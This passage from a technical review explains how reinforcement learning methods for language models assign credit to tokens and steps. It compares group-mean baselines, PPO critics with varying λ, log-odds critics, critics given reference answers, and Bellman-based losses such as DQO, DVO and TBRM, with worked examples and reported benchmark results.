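Suppose the base model's choice in the running example depends on a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing A over B. When A and B are equally likely, the true gradient is 0.05. Estimating it from one sampled solution, using the reward alone, gives a standard deviation of 0.22. Subtracting the prefix value of 0.20 as a baseline lowers this to 0.19. The baseline helps more on easy problems. If the success rates after A and B were 0.90 and 0.70, subtracting the baseline would lower the standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.19.

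### Group averages instead of a critic

PPO, the usual method in early language-model training, gets its baseline from a critic and limits how far each update can change a token's probability. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of solutions to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

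If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero. For a question the model solves 20% of the time, this happens in 17% of groups.

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line counts against all the good lines before it. This adds noise more than bias, because the good lines also appear in solutions that succeed. Including a solution's own reward in the mean isn't a serious problem either. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that, without the division by $\sigma_r$, it only multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

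According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with GRPO. A critic takes extra memory and computation, and its estimates can be unreliable. But with GRPO, training has to wait for the slowest solution in each group.

### How far to trust the critic

A critic can supply more than a baseline. It can also estimate the value after a token, which removes the noise from everything the model writes later. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on these estimates. With $\hat{V}$ for the critic's prediction and no discounting, the formula is

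$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where $r_t$ is zero before the last token and the value after the end is zero. This is generalised advantage estimation. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. At λ = 0, the advantage of any token but the last is the predicted change in value, $\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$.

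In the running example, an accurate critic makes λ = 0 look ideal, but a bad one makes it harmful:

| Advantage estimate for the choice of A or B | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, exact critic | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| λ = 0, exact critic | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| λ = 1, critic with the values of A and B swapped | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| λ = 0, critic with the values of A and B swapped | −0.05 | 0.00 |

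At λ = 1, a wrong prediction can make the gradient noisier but can't change its average direction, whereas at λ = 0 the swapped values push the model towards B every time.

Between these extremes, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the advantage of token $t$. A value of 0.95, common in other areas of reinforcement learning, gives a reward 100 tokens away a weight of 0.6%. At 1,000 tokens, the weight is less than one part in 10²², and the update depends almost entirely on the critic. Several recent methods therefore adjust λ to the length of the solution:

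$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

For long solutions, the weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length, which is 51% for α = 1.5 and 14% for α = 0.5. The critic usually trains with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the outcome of the whole solution.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the start of an 8,192-token solution. The lower value led to significantly higher rewards on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, although with only two random seeds. They note that many earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with much smaller values, such as 0.95. At such values the final reward hardly counts, so those studies could easily have missed a benefit from light bootstrapping.

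### Critics that miss the turning points

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic with fresh rollouts. The current model writes several completions from the points before and after each step of a training solution, and the step's advantage is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. With eight rollouts from each point in the running example, the gradient estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of about 0.10, roughly half that of λ = 1 with an exact critic.

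The model changes with every update, so the program has to generate new rollouts throughout training. This is why the similar rewards that Singh and colleagues tested did so poorly at an equal token budget.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, used rollouts to test how well an ordinary PPO critic tracks the value of a partial solution. They took Qwen3-8B-Base's solutions to 64 training problems at five points in training and ran 128 completions from each of nine positions in every solution. They then checked how often the critic and the rollouts agreed on whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring positions. Agreement was 50.3% at the first checkpoint, about chance, and fell to 45.9% at the last. In one solution, a false claim that an equation had only one root lowered the rollouts' success rate by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

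Sampling noise can explain part of the low agreement, because most steps barely change the value and even a perfect critic can't predict the sign of a random fluctuation. But in a related test with a fixed policy, counting only changes larger than one standard error raised the agreement of ordinary critics to just over 51%.

The main experiments ran PPO with λ = 1, so these errors didn't bias its gradient. But the critic failed to separate good tokens from bad ones within a solution, and its changing predictions added noise. With a low λ, the same errors could have pushed the model in the wrong direction.

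### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Futing Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around a property of success probabilities. Each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the solution will succeed ($R = 1$) or fail ($R = 0$). Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{V(s_t)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1) + (1-V(s_t))\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

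Dividing the probability of success by the probability of failure removes the denominator. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) = \text{logit}\,V(s_t) + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

where $\text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, the log-odds of success. In the running example, the prefix value of 0.20 has log-odds of −1.39. Step A appears in 75% of the base model's successful solutions and 43.75% of its failed ones, so it adds log(0.75/0.4375) = 0.54. The result, −0.85, corresponds to the correct value of 0.30.

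An ordinary critic predicts each prefix's value separately. TPPO's critic outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds all the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right)$$

where σ is the inverse of the logit. It trains with cross-entropy on the final outcomes and requires no extra rollouts or step labels. Any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can take this form, so the formula doesn't rule out wrong values. It changes which values are easy to learn. An output near zero leaves the value unchanged, which suits text in which most tokens have little effect. The training signal for each output also comes from the errors at all later positions.

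The next table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems after training on about 30,000 problems.

| Starting model | Solutions per problem | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | – | 37.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | – | 54.0 | 64.1 |

With eight solutions per problem, TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. On Llama3.2-3B, however, TPPO scored only 0.9 points higher than GRPO (19.9 against 19.0), while PPO scored 16.3. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

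The gain in tracking was much smaller than the gain in accuracy. To isolate the effect of the critic's design, Futing Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained different critics on it. TPPO's critic matched the rollouts' direction of change 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. During full training, TPPO's lead over PPO grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points, but each critic was then scoring solutions from its own policy.

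Estimating the overall level of success accurately may matter more than predicting the direction of small changes. On competition problems, TPPO's predictions were closer to the rollout estimates at every position tested. With λ = 1, a more accurate estimate of the level directly reduces the noise in the gradient.

Another of the paper's tests exaggerates the improvement. It compares the sign of each critic's advantage with a reference from rollouts, and TPPO's agreement was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. But if all the rollouts from a prefix end the same way as the original solution, the reference is exactly zero and almost no prediction can match it. Such prefixes were probably more common with PPO. At the last checkpoint, the estimated value changed between neighbouring positions 49% of the time for PPO and 68% for TPPO. This 19-point gap equals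 the gap in agreement, and the two gaps are within two points of each other at every checkpoint.

### A critic that sees the answer

Venkatraman and colleagues made the critic's task easier instead of changing its form. Their critic reads the prefix along with information the policy can't see, such as the reference answer or other solutions to the same problem. In Sudoku, for example, a critic with the solved grid only has to compare two numbers to judge whether a move is right, while a critic without it has to solve much of the puzzle.

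The gradient stays unbiased if the extra information $z$ is independent of the next token given the prefix. The reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the model started writing, and the other solutions do because the model sampled them separately. Knowing $z$ then leaves the next token's probabilities at $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so the baseline $b(s,z)$ cancels just as $b(s)$ did.

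The critic can't be given the solution's own later tokens or its reward. If it were, it could predict the outcome perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The guarantee also assumes λ = 1, or a perfect critic if λ is lower.

The main experiments compared three baselines for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with λ = 1: the group mean, an ordinary critic and the critic with extra information. The tasks were Reasoning Gym, the mixture of puzzles from the λ test; CodeIO, in which the model predicts a program's input or output; and Sudoku, with one cell filled per turn. The extra information was the correct answer, except on CodeIO, where it was three other solutions and their rewards.

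Training with the critic that had extra information produced the highest training reward in every setting. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight solutions per problem. The ordinary critic did better than the group mean on Reasoning Gym, slightly worse on CodeIO and clearly worse on Sudoku. The CodeIO result applies most widely, because a developer who already samples groups has other solutions available even without a reference answer.

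These are training rewards from two or three random seeds per task, not accuracies on separate test problems. The comparison with the group mean also favours the critics because they used two additional eight-GPU machines, which doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym. The two critics used equal hardware, so there is better evidence that the extra information helps than that having a critic helps at all.

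### Mixing the group mean with a critic

An untrained critic can give a worse baseline than the group mean, so Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which combines them:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,\hat{V}(s_t)$$

Here $b_{\text{group}}$ is the mean reward of the other solutions to the same problem. Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that minimizes the squared error in predicting that batch's rewards, averages it with earlier results, and uses the average for the next batch. Using the new average on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is subtracted from, which would bias the gradient.

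A mixture of the critic's estimate and the mean score of the other solutions in the group can be more accurate than either alone. Suppose a problem has a success rate of 0.20 and a group has four solutions. The mean of the other three has a standard deviation of 0.23. If the critic's error at the start of the solution is independent of that mean and has a standard deviation of 0.30, the best weight on the critic, ρ, is 0.37, and the standard deviation of the mixture's error is 0.18. If the critic's falls to 0.10, the best ρ rises to 0.84 and the mixture's falls to 0.09.

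TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, including the newly added MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics proofs. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, roughly matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku. The ordinary critic did worst on Sudoku, even though that task had the highest final ρ. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic eventually became useful, but that relying on it too early had already slowed the policy's progress.

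### Batch size and the training of the critic

Whether a critic helps also depends on how many solutions go into each update. Averaging over more solutions reduces noise but not bias, so a critic's advantage should shrink as batches grow. Wei and colleagues express this through the cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a batch of $B$ solutions, it is approximately

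$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach and ν measures the noise. Suppose PPO has $c$ = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has $c$ = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 solutions per batch, PPO's similarity is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. They are equal at 1,500, and GRPO is better beyond that.

To test this, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with batches of 4 to 4,096 solutions. PPO generally did better with small batches. GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO (α = 0.1) at a batch size of 1,024. It matched the lightly bootstrapped version (α = 1.5) from 256 solutions onwards but did not overtake it. For agents working in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns, PPO led until the largest batch, 2,048, where the methods tied. Each terminal setting had only one training run. The critic's benefit justified its extra computation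 at small budgets, but not once GRPO had caught up.

This qualifies the results from *LE CRITIQUE*, where each batch had only 64 or 128 solutions. It is also consistent with them, because the critics in both papers had extra information.

How developers train the critic may matter as much as whether they use one. Before training the policy, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trained their critic on solutions from models of different strengths, because the initial policy wrote few solutions that were both long and correct. They also found that the newly added output layer produced gradients so large that the usual limit on gradient size shrank the updates to the rest of the network, so they raised the limit from 1 to 10.

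S3AC, with λ = 1 for the critic and α = 1.5 for the policy, raised the average score of a 397-billion-parameter model to 87.3, compared with 85.1 for an improved version of GRPO, and did better on all five benchmarks. At 35 billion parameters, the scores were 80.5 and 76.4, but S3AC also used its critic to choose problems of medium difficulty in that comparison. The gains on two 1.5-billion-parameter models were 0.6 and 1.9 points. When the 35-billion-parameter model wrote only one solution per problem, S3AC still reached 80.9, while two methods without critics peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined.

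### Q-values inside the language model

A developer can also train the language model directly on value targets. With a KL penalty of size β, the best policy's probabilities already contain the advantage of each action. Combining this fact with the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V_\beta(s_{t+1}) - V_\beta(s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. Training can then minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

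Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, did this for every token with a separate value network $V_\phi$. The method, DQO, minimises

$$\left(V_\phi(s_t) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - r_t - G^\lambda(s_{t+1})\right)^2$$

The target $G^\lambda$ mixes later value estimates with the rewards and KL penalties in the rest of the solution. DQO trains on a fixed set of solutions, 20 per problem, and gives more weight to those the current model is more likely to write.

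The table compares DQO with other methods that train on fixed solutions. DPO learns from pairs of correct and wrong solutions. DRO uses a loss similar to DQO's but treats the whole solution as one action. "Qwen" is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on long solutions.

| Training | Gemma-7B, GSM8K | Gemma-7B, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 17.0 | 58.6 | 14.3 |
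| Imitation of correct solutions | 53.6 | 21.7 | 71.4 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 68.2 | 17.4 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 66.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 74.2 | 25.3 |

DQO's lead over DRO is small for Gemma but 7 to 8 points for Qwen, whose solutions are much longer. One would expect this if token-level values matter more in long solutions. But training Qwen only to imitate correct solutions came within three points of DQO, so most of the improvement over the untrained model doesn't depend on values.

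Bootstrapping didn't help DQO either. The best setting was λ = 1, where the targets contain no later value estimates. Lowering λ to 0.95 reduced Gemma's accuracy to 60.2% on GSM8K and 22.6% on MATH. Ji and colleagues also added rewards to failed solutions, using hard labels from 20 rollouts per prefix. This improved Gemma's accuracy by only 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH.

### Targets from a tree search

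Direct Value Optimization (DVO), from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, works on steps instead of tokens and fixes the values before each round of training. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \left[r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)\right]\right)^2$$

The values $\hat{V}$ can come from a tree search or from a value model trained on the outcomes of complete solutions. With Llama-3-8B, the tree search worked better. It averages real outcomes that follow a particular prefix, whereas the value model generalises from other solutions. Accuracy dropped when the search ran for too few iterations, and running more than 40 generally gave better results, which suggests that noise in the targets matters.

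Hongbo Zhang and colleagues therefore used tree search for their main experiments, with up to 80 iterations per problem. They trained for three rounds, with 10,000 problems in each. The table shows accuracy before training, with the best of four competing methods, and with DVO.

| Model | GSM8K: before | Best other | DVO | MATH: before | Best other | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 81.4 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
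| Llama-3-8B | 74.6 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.4 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

The competing methods imitated correct solutions or learned from labels of good and bad ones. One of them, Step-DPO, also compared individual steps, so training on steps rather than whole solutions doesn't fully explain DVO's lead over it. DVO did worse when it treated each solution as a single step, but it still beat DPO.

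The loss assumes KL-regularised values, but the tree search estimates ordinary averages. In the running example, with β = 0.1 (the best setting in the paper), the averages give A a target of (0.30 − 0.20)/0.1 = 1. A's probability would have to rise from 0.50 to 1.36, which is impossible, while B's would fall to 0.18. The regularised values give probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which sum to 1. Training on the averages still favours the better step, but it can't satisfy the equation behind the loss.

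### One equation for the whole solution

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, removed the separate source of values. A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits is free to represent the value of a prefix. Their method, TBRM, reads it as

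$$V_\theta(s) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(\text{logit}_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

Instead of squaring the Bellman error at each token, TBRM adds the errors along a solution and squares the total. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the question $q$ remains:

$$\left(V_\theta(q) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \frac{r}{\beta}\right)^2$$

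where $r$ is the final reward. This is close to the loss in OAPL, which estimates the question's value from a group of solutions.

Yuan and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives a nearly optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, even if another model wrote the solutions, as long as those solutions cover the relevant text. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal values, but it doesn't need Bellman completeness, the stricter condition that fitted Q-iteration requires. The experiments didn't test training on another model's solutions, because the current model wrote new ones for every update.

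Two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on about 17,000 problems. The table gives the average of the published scores on six sets of mathematics problems after equal numbers of training steps.

| Method | Solutions per problem | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

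The differences are about one point, and Yuan and colleagues describe TBRM in their conference abstract as matching or surpassing PPO and GRPO. The savings in computation are clearer. With one solution per problem, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four solutions per problem, but scored about one point lower.

TBRM is based on a Bellman equation, but it doesn't assign separate credit to each token. The gradient of its loss multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the same total error for every token in a solution, much as GRPO gives every token the same advantage. It therefore takes many solutions to separate good tokens from bad ones.

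*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) moved the method even closer to GRPO by subtracting from each solution's error the average error of the other solutions to the same problem. The value of the question is the same for all these solutions, so it cancels in this part of the loss, which had 80% to 99% of the weight. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the trained model solved 84% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 74% for policy-gradient training with a group baseline.
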